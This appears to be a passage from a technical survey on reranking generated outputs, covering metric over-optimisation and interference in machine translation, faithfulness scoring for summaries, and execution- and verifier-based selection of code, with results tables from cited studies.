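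*Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding, the main alternative, returns the candidate that is most similar to the others. A reference-based metric scores each candidate against every other candidate as if the other were the reference, and the system picks the candidate with the highest average score. If the similarities are 0.8 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.6 between B and C, the averages are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C, so the system returns B. The method assumes that the generator is right on average. Like best-of-n, it leaves log p out of the final choice. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 100 candidates need about 10,000 comparisons, while reranking them with a QE metric needs only 100 scores. Fernandes and colleagues therefore also tried a two-stage method, in which tuned reranking shortens the list before MBR decoding selects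 from it.

### Gains on metrics and gains with human raters

Each cell in the table shows the COMET score followed by the average human rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Fixed reranking used COMET-QE, and the other methods used COMET, either to tune the weights or to compare candidates. An asterisk marks a human rating significantly higher than beam search's.

| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
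|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.580 / 4.28 | 0.536 / 3.62 | 0.303 / 3.68 | 0.481 / 3.92 |
| Fixed reranking | 0.601 / 4.19 | 0.621 / 3.25 | 0.407 / 3.67 | 0.555 / 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 0.628 / 4.33 | 0.644 / 3.65 | 0.472 / 3.90* | 0.639 / 4.05* |
| MBR decoding | 0.636 / 4.27 | 0.624 / 3.66 | 0.448 / 3.79* | 0.613 / 4.05* |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 0.642 / 4.30 | 0.674 / 3.72* | 0.501 / 3.83* | 0.661 / 4.09* |

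Fixed reranking raised COMET on all four datasets, but human ratings fell on three and stayed level on the fourth. With the large English–German generator, BLEU fell from 36.0 to 29.8. That drop was some evidence of worse translations, but it was not conclusive, since linguists in the study by Freitag and colleagues preferred a system with lower BLEU.

Tuned reranking improved the human rating on every dataset, but only the gains with the small generator were statistically significant. On English–German the small generator gained 0.22 and the large one 0.05, probably because the large generator's translations left less to correct.

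A second human study used MQM to score the large generators' translations, where higher is better. For English–Russian, beam search scored 79.8, fixed reranking 76.3, tuned reranking 86.0 and the two-stage method 86.8. Fixed reranking raised critical errors from 49 to 80, while tuned reranking cut major errors from 239 to 141, largely through better word choice. For English–German, the differences were small: beam search scored 95.7, fixed reranking 93.5 and tuned reranking 96.2.

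The comparison favours tuned reranking but doesn't isolate the contribution of the likelihood term, because tuned reranking also uses four metrics instead of one and sets its weights using human references. Any of these three differences could reduce the harm when COMET-QE overrates a candidate.

### A reranker trained to predict BLEU

The QE metrics in that study use data and parameters that the generator never had, so some of the benefit may come from those. Vassertail and Levy removed this advantage. Their reranker starts as a copy of the translation model, with a small new output layer that turns the model's internal representation of the finished translation into a number between 0 and 1. To train it, they had the translation model translate its own training sentences in several ways, computed the BLEU score of each result against the reference, and used that score divided by 100 as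 the target.

The hybrid, which mixes the reranker's score with the average log-probability as described earlier, slightly beat the reranker alone on all four language pairs. On English–German, the average log-probability alone scored 28.23, the reranker 28.51 and the hybrid 28.69. On English–Russian, the reranker was no better than the average log-probability (17.91 against 17.92), but the hybrid reached 18.09.

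The hybrid also needed fewer training examples to beat the average log-probability than the reranker alone, which needed dozens of translations of each source sentence and stopped improving much beyond about 64. With enough examples, the reranker's scores followed the BLEU ranking of the whole candidate list clearly better than the log-probability did, but its top choice was only slightly better. The hybrid achieved about a seventh of the available gain on Romanian–English, but only 5% to 10% on the other three language pairs.

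Vassertail and Levy suggest that larger gains in earlier work came partly from more data and larger models, but they did not test this directly. They also measured success only in BLEU, which the reranker learned to predict.

### Why the measured gain exceeds the real one

Ordinary errors in a metric can lead to over-optimisation. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The candidate with the highest score probably has both high quality and a large error in its favour. With 100 candidates, the top score is on average about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality above the mean. Only about 1.8 of those are real quality and the rest is error, so evaluating with the same metric would show twice the real gain.

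A different metric helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first metric. If its errors vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's errors, the measured gain is about 2.7 units, still 50% above the true gain.

In this simple model, selection always improves quality somewhat, but in practice it can lower quality when the metric's largest errors favour bad translations. A system that samples its candidates also starts at a disadvantage if the average sample is worse than the greedy translation it is compared with.

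Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured the effect with 128 candidates per sentence from the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. They selected translations by fixed reranking with QE metrics and by MBR decoding with reference-based metrics, then scored all the selected translations with every metric. The table shows the results of selecting with MetricX-QE, averaged over 14 language pairs.

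| Metric used for evaluation | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX-QE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 | better |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 | better |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | better |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 | better |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 | worse |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 | worse |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 17.6 | worse |

Human raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and judged the translations that MetricX-QE chose to be worse overall than those from greedy decoding. Scoring MetricX-QE's choices with XCOMET-XXL, apparently a separate metric, would have shown an improvement. The raters checked translations chosen by eight single metrics. None of these metrics generally beat greedy decoding, and in four cases the result was significantly worse for a particular language pair.

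The types of error also changed. For Chinese user reviews translated into English, selection with MetricX-QE cut the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.18 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.20. In one example, a seller says that an order hasn't been shipped yet, but MBR decoding with MetricX chose a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. MBR decoding can make this mistake because a metric like MetricX compares candidates with each other and not with the source, so a translation with an error can be chosen if many candidates share that error.

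Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR decoding with a single metric to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues think their result differs because generators have improved. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent and were rated higher than the human references, so MBR decoding could add little fluency and its loss of accuracy mattered more.

### Interference between metrics

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it *metric interference* when the same metric, or a related one, influences a system's output and then evaluates it. This happens directly in reranking and MBR decoding. It can also happen indirectly, when developers use the metric to filter training data or as a training reward.

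In a test on English–Chinese translation with 20 candidates from the model Tower-v2-7B, MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and the score on xCOMET, a related metric, from 87.3 to 88.0. BLEURT fell slightly, and chrF, which counts matching character sequences, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. For about 63% of the sentences, either both COMET and chrF rose or neither did. In most of the rest, a third of all sentences, COMET rose and chrF did not.

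At the 2024 WMT competition, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR decoding came first on all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human raters. Pombal and colleagues checked how well different metrics ranked this system against its competitors. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which equals 1 when a metric ranks every pair of systems as people do and with the same confidence. COMET, which the system had used for decoding, scored 0.828. xCOMET and MetricX, which it had not used, scored 0.820 and 0.822, so replacing COMET with either would not have improved the evaluation.

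### Ensembles, corrections and human evaluation

One remedy is to choose candidates with several metrics. The most successful method in the study by Kovacs and colleagues ranks the 128 candidates separately by each metric and returns the one with the best average rank. Averaging ranks avoids having to put the scores on a common scale or tune weights, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. An ensemble of learned and text-overlap metrics significantly beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation and was the best system on five of the six language pairs. In the seller example, CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 gave the false translation low scores, and the ensemble chose an accurate one.

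This evidence comes from a single generator, and only one rater judged each translation. Using an ensemble also leaves fewer metrics for evaluation, because any metric that helps choose the output is no longer independent evidence of its quality.

Researchers can also set aside separate metrics for evaluation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses CometKiwi22 only to choose translations, then evaluates them with five other metrics and, for English–Japanese, human ratings. The human ratings matter because one of the five metrics, xCOMET, may favor translations chosen with CometKiwi22. When Kovacs and colleagues chose translations with CometKiwi22, the XCOMET-XXL score rose from 82.3 to 84.0, but the MetricX score hardly changed (1.58 to 1.57). Human raters did not check those translations, so it is unclear which metric better reflected their quality.

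Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the affected metric instead. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations that no metric helped to choose. It then replaces the suspect COMET scores with its predictions. The correction left soft pairwise accuracy at 0.828 in the main test and raised it from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems. The best of several variants reached 0.866, but the team compared the variants on the same test data, so that figure is probably optimistic. The method also requires evaluators to know which metric a system used, and the other metrics may share some of COMET's bias.

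Evaluating with an ensemble of metrics did not solve the problem at WMT in 2025. For most language pairs, the organisers averaged five scores: two from language models acting as judges, two from learned reference-based metrics and one from a QE metric. They warned that the result might favour systems that use reranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that also had human evaluation, but human raters placed it considerably lower, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human evaluation, where it was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs.

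Shy-hunyuan-MT's advantage came from training rather than reranking. Its developers had used xCOMET and a language-model judge as rewards, which the organisers think may explain the discrepancy. The scores for Egyptian Arabic fit that explanation. xCOMET scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini (0.388 to 0.267), while GPT-4.1, acting as judge, scored it below Gemini (75.0 to 84.5). Gemini came eighth in the combined ranking.

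Many evaluators have since moved to language-model judges. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) cites WMT results from 2025 in which xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlated well with human evaluation, while strong language models did. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from another developer, reports that such judges clearly beat chrF, COMET22 and xCOMET in the 2026 comparison. The gap was modest for ranking whole systems, where the best evaluator had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.924 and chrF had 0.890.

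These judges are also open to interference. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 for MBR decoding on Chinese–English, the Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Some teams at WMT 2025 also used the organisers' judging method as a training reward.

Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate all the systems in 2026 and that automatic metrics would no longer determine which ones reached human evaluation. WMT (2026) makes a possible exception for obviously bad outliers. Human scores also have a margin of error. In the 2025 competition, the correlation between annotators who scored the same translations was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese.

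## Summaries checked against their source

A summary should be *faithful*, meaning that its source supports everything in it. Language models can write fluent summaries that are unfaithful. From an article about a duchess expecting her second child, one system produced the sentence "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". A generator can give such a sentence a high log p because the sentence reuses the article's words in a natural order.

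Most experiments on faithfulness use two English news datasets, CNN/DM and XSum. CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with multi-sentence summaries that stay close to the article's wording. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that rephrase much more.

### Entailment as a score

*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. An NLI model assigns probabilities to the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. The premise "The mayor opened a new bridge on Monday" entails "The mayor opened a bridge" and contradicts "The bridge opened on Friday". It is neutral towards "The bridge cost £2 million". A neutral statement is also an error in a summary, because the source doesn't support it. Rerankers therefore usually use the probability of entailment as the external score.

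NLI benchmarks mostly contain short texts, so scoring a whole summary needs an extra rule. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, compared each summary sentence with every sentence of the article, kept the highest entailment probability, and averaged these values over the summary:

s(x,y) = (1/n) Σⱼ max over d of N(d, yⱼ)

Here n is the number of summary sentences, d is a sentence of the article, and N is the entailment probability. If the best matches for two summary sentences score 0.98 and 0.40, the summary scores 0.69. Taking the maximum treats one supporting sentence as enough, so a summary sentence that correctly combines facts from two places in the article may score low.

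### Off-the-shelf models as rerankers

Falke and colleagues took 200 CNN/DM articles, sampled five candidate summaries for each from a beam of 100, and had crowd workers label every candidate as correct or incorrect. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect candidates, so a perfect reranker would have made no errors on these. They ranked the candidates by the NLI score alone, without log p. The table also gives each model's accuracy on one of two standard benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI.

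| Ranking by | Benchmark accuracy | Incorrect summary ranked first | Errors removed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | – | 42.1% | – | – |
| Decomposable attention | 86.4% (SNLI) | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| ESIM | 88.5% (SNLI) | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 73.7% (MultiNLI) | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| InferSent | 70.3% (MultiNLI) | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 83.6% (MultiNLI) | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

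Only BERT clearly helped, and it still left more than half of the errors. Decomposable attention did about as badly as choosing at random. InferSent had the lowest accuracy on MultiNLI but reranked better than the shortcut-stacked encoders.

The team, which did not yet have the BERT model, then used ESIM to rerank all 100 beam candidates for each of 100 test articles. ESIM removed 11 errors and added 14, which raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. The difference of three summaries could be chance, but ESIM did not repeat its small gain on the first set.

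Falke and colleagues suggest that benchmark accuracy didn't carry over because the benchmark texts differ from news articles and because NLI models tend to treat shared words as evidence of entailment. One article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. One candidate sentence was that the house "was built for inspection", and all five models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%. InferSent gave it 99%, but gave a correct alternative only 34%. Word overlap is an especially poor guide in reranking because most of the candidates reuse many words from the same article. On 373 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence, ESIM did best but still ranked the incorrect one higher 32.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for people. The annotated summaries are still used for testing, and *Thomson*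 (2026), a report on a continually trained language model, includes 400 items from them.

A scorer built for summaries did better. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined four faithfulness metrics, with weights fitted to human judgements, and used the combined score to choose among ten beam candidates. They had found that reranking with a single metric often lowered the scores on the others, much as it did in translation. Human judges found no factual error in 49.5% of 200 reranked XSum summaries, up from 43.5% for plain beam search, a difference of 12 summaries. On CNN/DM, where plain beam search already made few errors, the figure rose from 98.0% to 98.5%.

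### Discriminative Adversarial Search

Reranking finished summaries can't recover a faithful one that the beam has already dropped. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, therefore scored partial candidates during the search. Their scorer is a *discriminator*, a classifier that takes the article x and the summary so far y and estimates the probability D that a human wrote y. They trained it on human and machine summaries cut off at every length, so it can score unfinished text. At each step, the search extends the partial candidates and keeps the ten extensions with the highest log-likelihood. It then ranks those ten by log p(y|x) + λ log D(x,y) and keeps enough of the best to fill the beam.

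The team used λ = 1 in its main experiments. In validation runs with the first version of the discriminator, BLEU-1, which counts single words that match the reference summaries, rose from 27.7 at λ = 0 to 28.4 at λ = 1, then fell to 24.3 at λ = 5. Repetition, which is easy to detect, kept falling. At the same three values of λ, the excess of repeated three-word phrases over human summaries was 21.5, 12.9 and 2.2 percentage points. Scialom and colleagues think that a large weight picks tokens that the generator cannot continue from well.

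Retraining the discriminator on the summaries that the search produced directly counters over-optimisation, because the discriminator learns from candidates it had overrated. At λ = 5, retraining raised BLEU-1 from 24.3 to 27.5.

On the CNN/DM test set, the generator scored 43.08 on ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap with a reference. The search scored 42.90 with the first discriminator and 44.05 with the retrained one. The average length difference from the human summaries shrank from 40 tokens to 17. The first discriminator took about 500 minutes to train on one graphics card, and retraining took about 500 more. The search also needs ten discriminator scores per token, or about 600 for a 60-token summary.

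None of these results measures faithfulness. The discriminator estimates whether a text looks human-written, but human-written summaries can also contain unsupported claims. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 70% of XSum's reference summaries do.

### Beam search weighted by entailment

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, brought NLI itself into the search. Because NLI models expect complete sentences, they completed each partial summary greedily before scoring it, as Hargreaves and colleagues had done for restaurant descriptions. With a beam of five, each step works as follows:

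1. For each partial candidate, take the ten most likely next tokens.
2. Complete each of the resulting summaries greedily, with extra attention to the parts of the article most related to the words so far.
3. Compute the probability P_entail that the article entails the completed summary.
4. Average it with the generator's probability P for the new token: (1 − a)P + aP_entail.
5. Add the average to the candidate's running score and keep the best five.

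The NLI scoring starts only after a minimum number of words, since very short beginnings tend to lead to the same completion. Sridhar and Visser set a to 0.8. (Their pseudocode swaps the two weights, but they describe raising a to increase faithfulness, which fits the formula above.) One example involved a car accident in which the tennis player Venus Williams was involved and which led to a man's death. With a = 0, all five candidates contained the false claim that Williams had died, but none did with a = 0.2 or 0.8.

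The wider results are weak. On 820 CNN/DM articles, the method scored below plain beam search on all four automatic faithfulness metrics, and on XSum the results were mixed. Four people rated the faithfulness of summaries of 50 articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The method averaged 3.48 and plain beam search 3.37. Sridhar and Visser report a statistically significant advantage over two other methods for reducing errors, but not over plain beam search.

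Reranking takes a lot of computation, because each step can require 50 completions and 50 NLI scores. Sridhar and Visser propose reranking less often, and on XSum the automatic scores were identical to four decimal places whether they reranked every two, four or eight tokens. This could mean that frequent reranking is unnecessary, or that the reranker seldom changed the output.

### Averaging probabilities and adding logarithms

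Scialom and colleagues add log-probabilities, while Sridhar and Visser average probabilities. Two invented candidates show how the rules differ when the external score is very low.

| Candidate | P | P_entail | Average (a = 0.5) | log P + log P_entail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | **0.455** | −4.71 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.400 | **−1.90** |

Averaging selects A, although the NLI model gives it an entailment probability close to zero. Even if that probability were exactly zero, A's average would be 0.45, still higher than B's. The sum of logarithms falls without limit as any score approaches zero, so only under that rule can a near-zero score alone rule out a candidate.

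Raising a helps, but it doesn't rule out a candidate with P_entail = 0. At a = 0.8, B beats A by 0.46 to 0.19, but a candidate with P = 0.9 and P_entail = 0 would still score 0.18, ahead of one with P = 0.3 and P_entail = 0.1, which would score 0.14.

Adding token probabilities across steps causes a similar problem. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 add up to 1.80, more than the 1.50 from three tokens at 0.5 each, even though the first sequence is about 150 times less probable. Every extra token also raises the total, so the sum favors longer finished candidates, whereas raw log-likelihood favors shorter ones.

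Letting one very low score rule out a candidate is useful only if the scorer's lowest scores are reliable. If an NLI model wrongly gives a faithful summary a probability near zero, adding logarithms discards the summary, while averaging may keep it.

### Completing the summary or scoring it as it stands

Wan and colleagues also completed partial summaries, but they added the weighted score to the log-likelihood. Their scorer measured how closely the completed summary matched the article's content. The best weight was 25 on CNN/DM and 55 on XSum. These weights are large because the scores vary little. On XSum, the average scores for the methods they compared were between 0.88 and 0.91, and at a weight of 55, a difference of 0.01 changes the total by 0.55. They tried no weight above 55, so the best weight for XSum may be higher.

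This method has the strongest support from human checking. Judges found no factual error in 56.5% of its XSum summaries, compared with 43.5% for plain beam search and 49.5% for reranking finished candidates. Part of the gain came from copying more of the article's wording, though in relative terms faithfulness rose about four times as much as rephrasing fell. Processing the test articles took 33 hours for XSum and about 70 for CNN/DM, compared with about four for beam search.

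Completion has another drawback besides its cost. If the completed summary contains an error, the scorer can't tell whether the error was already in the partial text or came from the completion. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, avoided this by training a small NLI model on unfinished text. They count a partial summary as entailed if some sensible way of finishing it would be. When the entailment probability p of an extension falls below 0.5, their method adds a penalty to the generator's raw score for the new token:

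λ log(p / (1 − p))

The penalty is −2.2λ at p = 0.1 and −4.6λ at p = 0.01. The score does not change when p is above 0.5. In early trials the team also rewarded high values of p, but the summaries got worse.

On XSum, reranking during beam search raised the share of supported sentences from 66.7% to 74.8% with a one-billion-parameter generator, compared with 70.9% for a method that completes each summary first. Beam search reranking took 4.8 seconds per summary, while the completion method took 114. With an eight-billion-parameter generator, the share rose from 81.5% to 87.0%. These percentages come from MiniCheck, an automatic fact-checking model also used to choose the 0.5 threshold, so they may be slightly too high. Ratings by GPT-4.1 also rose, but those are also automatic.

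### Language models as judges

A general language model can also choose among candidate summaries when given the article. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MAMM-Refine* with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using summaries that human annotators had already checked. Each set contained one faithful summary and two, three or four unfaithful ones. The table shows the percentage of sets in which each method picked the faithful summary, for two collections.

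| Method | MediaSum: 2 unfaithful | 3 | 4 | MeetingBank: 2 unfaithful | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33 | 25 | 20 | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| MiniCheck | 56.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 80.0 | 53.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 53.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.6 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 78.1 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Both, after discussion | 92.3 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 81.3 | 68.8 | 62.5 |

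The two judges together did best when the list had two or three unfaithful summaries, but MiniCheck beat them on both collections when it had four. That is discouraging for reranking, where lists are often longer. The samples were also small, since 92.3% and 45.5% correspond to 12 out of 13 and 5 out of 11. The human labels therefore support these judges on short lists that are certain to contain a faithful summary, but a real n-best list may not contain one. The team evaluated its full system, which also rewrites summaries, using MiniCheck and ratings from a GPT-4 model.

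Faithfulness scores can still vary with the choice of judge, even among newer models. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports 86% agreement with human judgements of faithfulness for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Romanian question answering, and 82% for the later Gemini 3 Pro. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, compared two models on 30 question-answering cases. One judge scored the first model 0.10 higher for keeping to the supplied information, but a stronger judge scoring the same answers found no clear difference.

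## Programs checked by running them

A scorer for computer programs can run each program and check its output, which provides evidence that doesn't come from a language model. A crash or an odd result often reveals a mistake that is hard to see in the code. An ordinary-looking result is weaker evidence that the program works, especially when the correct output is unknown.

### How LEVER scores a program

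Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, combined a generator's probabilities with a verifier that reads execution results. Their system answers a question as follows:

1. Sample 50 or 100 programs from the generator and remove duplicates.
2. Run each program and record its result, which may be a table, a value or an error message.
3. Give the verifier the question, the program and the result, and have it estimate the probability v that the program is correct.
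4. Multiply v by the generator's probability for the program.
5. Add up the products of all programs that gave the same result, and return a program from the group with the highest total.

If E(y) is the result of running program y, the score is

R(x,y) = Σ p(y′|x) × v(x, y′, E(y′)), summed over all candidates y′ with E(y′) = E(y)

Before the summing step, this is the general rule with s = log v and λ = 1. It ranks programs by the joint probability that they are generated and correct.

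Ni and colleagues chose sampling over beam search because earlier work suggested that beam search tends to produce degenerate programs, and because some of their generators, such as OpenAI's Codex, lacked an efficient version of it. Removing duplicates discards how often the generator wrote each program, and multiplying by p(y|x) restores that information.

To train the verifiers, the team sampled programs for questions with known answers, ran them, and labelled a program correct if its result matched the answer, so no one had to read the programs. The verifiers were about 0.5% of the generator's size. Training on 250 questions gave some improvement on every dataset where the team tried so few.

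### An example with four queries

The paper illustrates the method with the question of how many students in a class are between 20 and 30 years old. The generator writes database queries in SQL.

| Query | Result | Generator | Verifier | Product | Total for this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the students' names | John, … | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Counts the names | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 | **0.35** |
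| Counts the rows | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 | **0.35** |
| Uses a column that doesn't exist | Error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The generator alone would return the list of names, which doesn't answer the question. The verifier gives that query a low probability, partly because a question that starts with "how many" calls for a number. Combining the products for the two counting queries then gives the answer 5 the highest score.

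In this example, the system would also choose the answer 5 without the summing step, since 0.23 is the highest product. It would also choose 5 without the verifier if it added the generator's probabilities for each result, because 0.27 + 0.13 = 0.40.

Summing can also favour a wrong answer. Ni and colleagues point out that incorrect SQL queries often run without error and return something trivial, such as 0 or an empty table. If five such queries each have a product of 0.05, their total of 0.25 beats a single correct query with a product of 0.20.

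### Results on four benchmarks

The table shows the percentage of problems Codex solved with each of three selection methods. Error pruning discards programs that crash and picks the most probable of the rest. Spider and WikiTQ contain questions about databases and tables, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems to solve with Python, and MBPP contains short Python functions to write.

| Dataset | Greedy decoding | Error pruning + likelihood | LEVER |
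|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.9 |
| WikiTQ | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.8 |
| GSM8K | 67.2 | 72.6 | 84.5 |
| MBPP | 62.0 | 60.2 | 68.9 |

LEVER beat error pruning by 4.6 to 11.9 points, so its verifier learned to detect more than crashes. On MBPP, error pruning did worse than greedy decoding, even though it could choose from 100 samples.

The Spider figures may be inflated because they come from the development set, which the team also used to choose the verifier's base model. On MBPP, LEVER gained 14.3 points over greedy decoding on the 90 development problems but only 6.9 on the 500 test problems. Any inflation is probably smaller on Spider, because its development set has 1,032 questions and the three verifiers the team compared on it scored within 1.2 points of one another.

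LEVER has no tuned weight, but the choice of whether to normalise the generator's probability for length works like one. LEVER normalises it on the two Python datasets, where this helped, but not on the two SQL datasets. For programs of 50 tokens, normalising has the same effect on the ranking of individual programs as raising λ from 1 to 50.

### What each part contributes

Ni and colleagues retested LEVER without execution results in the verifier's input. With Codex, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on WikiTQ, 5.6 on MBPP, 3.0 on Spider and 1.2 on GSM8K. The losses were largest on WikiTQ and MBPP, where more of the sampled programs crashed.

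Two weaker generators, InCoder-6B and CodeGen-16B, often lost more. The table also shows the effect of scoring each program separately instead of summing the scores of programs that give the same result.

| Method | InCoder, Spider | InCoder, GSM8K | CodeGen, Spider | CodeGen, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error pruning + likelihood | 41.2 | 4.4 | 37.7 | 11.4 |
| LEVER | 54.1 | 11.9 | 51.0 | 22.1 |
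| LEVER without summing | 54.7 | 10.6 | 51.6 | 18.3 |
| LEVER without execution results | 48.5 | 5.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 |
| Oracle | 71.6 | 48.0 | 68.6 | 61.4 |

Summing improved results on GSM8K by 1.3 and 3.8 points but lowered them on Spider by 0.6 points with both generators. Ni and colleagues think this is because Python offers more ways to write the same correct program, while wrong SQL queries more often return the same trivial result.

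The evidence for keeping the generator's probability comes from a different test. The team sorted the sampled programs by score, discarded more and more from the bottom, and checked what share of the remaining programs was correct. The verifier was better than the generator at ranking obvious mistakes last. Among the top-ranked programs, however, the verifier's scores were a poor indicator of correctness on three of the four datasets, and the generator's were usually better. The product of the two scores worked best on all four. This supports combining them, but the test measures the ordering of all the programs and doesn't show how many more questions the system answers correctly when the scores are combined.

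LEVER failed most often because none of the sampled programs was correct. Cutting samples from 50 to 10 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on Spider and 5.2 on WikiTQ. The next most common reason was a wrong result of the same type and range as the right one. For example, one question asked which county comes first when counties are ranked by median family income. The right query sorted the incomes from highest to lowest and returned Sanders, but the wrong one sorted them from lowest to highest and returned Jefferson. Both results are county names, so they did little to help the verifier identify the right query.

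A verifier may also fail on programs from a different generator. On the GSM8K development set, a verifier trained on Codex's programs raised Codex's accuracy to 83.7%, compared with 72.1% for error pruning. With verifiers trained on programs by InCoder and CodeGen, Codex reached only 70.0% and 71.9%. Only about 2% of InCoder's programs and 5% of CodeGen's were correct, so those verifiers had few correct examples to train on.

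### Ranking programs without running them

Some programs can't be run because they need a database or other inputs that aren't available, or because running untrusted code is unsafe. They can still be reranked using only the instruction and the candidate programs themselves, which *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) calls *content-driven* reranking.

The simplest method of this kind ranks programs by the generator's likelihood, which is biased with or without length normalisation. Three invented programs show why.

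| Program | Tokens | Typical token probability | Log-likelihood | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 4 | 0.50 | **−2.77** | −0.693 |
| Correct | 40 | 0.90 | −4.21 | −0.105 |
| Repeats one line | 300 | 0.98 | −6.06 | **−0.020** |

Neither the raw score nor the average ranks the correct program first. As in translation, the raw score favours the shortest candidate. The average favours the repetitive one because each repeated line is easy to predict from the lines before it.

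Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, found both biases in practice. Accuracy fell as they sampled more programs and more degenerate ones entered the pool. To address this, they multiply p(y|x) by p(x|y), the probability of the instruction given the program, which is noisy-channel scoring with equal weights on the two directions. They compute both with the same language model, getting p(x|y) by putting the program first in the prompt and measuring the probability of the instruction that follows. An empty program makes almost any instruction equally plausible, so it gets a low score.

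To test this, the team planted three bad programs among the sampled ones. The raw likelihood gave too high a rank to a program with only a return statement, and the normalised likelihood did the same for one that printed the numbers from 1 to 50. The reverse score favoured a program that was only a comment repeating the instruction. Multiplying the scores from the two directions reduced all three biases. The team also removed trivial and highly repetitive programs and stripped out comments before ranking, which improved the plain likelihood's rankings too.

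Across six datasets, the combined score improved accuracy by up to 17 points over likelihood alone. Equal weights usually worked well, and tuning them added little. However, the method depends on the generator's probabilities being informative. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, tested it on Verilog, which is used to design digital circuits and is rare in training data. Averaged over six open models on the VerilogEval-v2 benchmark, greedy decoding solved 41.8% of problems, normalised likelihood 35.5% and the two-direction score 35.4%.

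LEVER's own verifier also seems to need execution results. In *The Larger the Better?*, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) used the released MBPP verifier to rank programs generated by Code Llama 7B, without tests or execution results. Adding the verifier's score to the likelihood score did not improve the ranking. A verifier might still be able to learn from code alone, because this one was trained with execution results, which were missing here, and on programs from Codex, not Code Llama. In the LEVER ablations, verifiers that were given no execution results still beat error pruning with both of the weaker generators.

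### Tests as a filter before ranking

LEVER's verifier estimates whether a program's output is plausible. A unit test is more informative because it specifies the expected output. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use tests when running all of them on every candidate is too slow. In *staged verification*, a few tests first remove failing programs, and a reward model then ranks the rest.

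The table gives results for programs written by a 7-billion-parameter generator. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy is the chance that the top-ranked program among 64 random candidates is correct. The majority vote picks the program the generator wrote most often.

| Selection method | CodeContests accuracy | CodeContests programs per second | HumanEval accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
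|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 6.3 | 23 | 81.4 | 69.7 |
| Ten tests, then majority vote | 17.1 | 121 | 92.5 | 86.1 |
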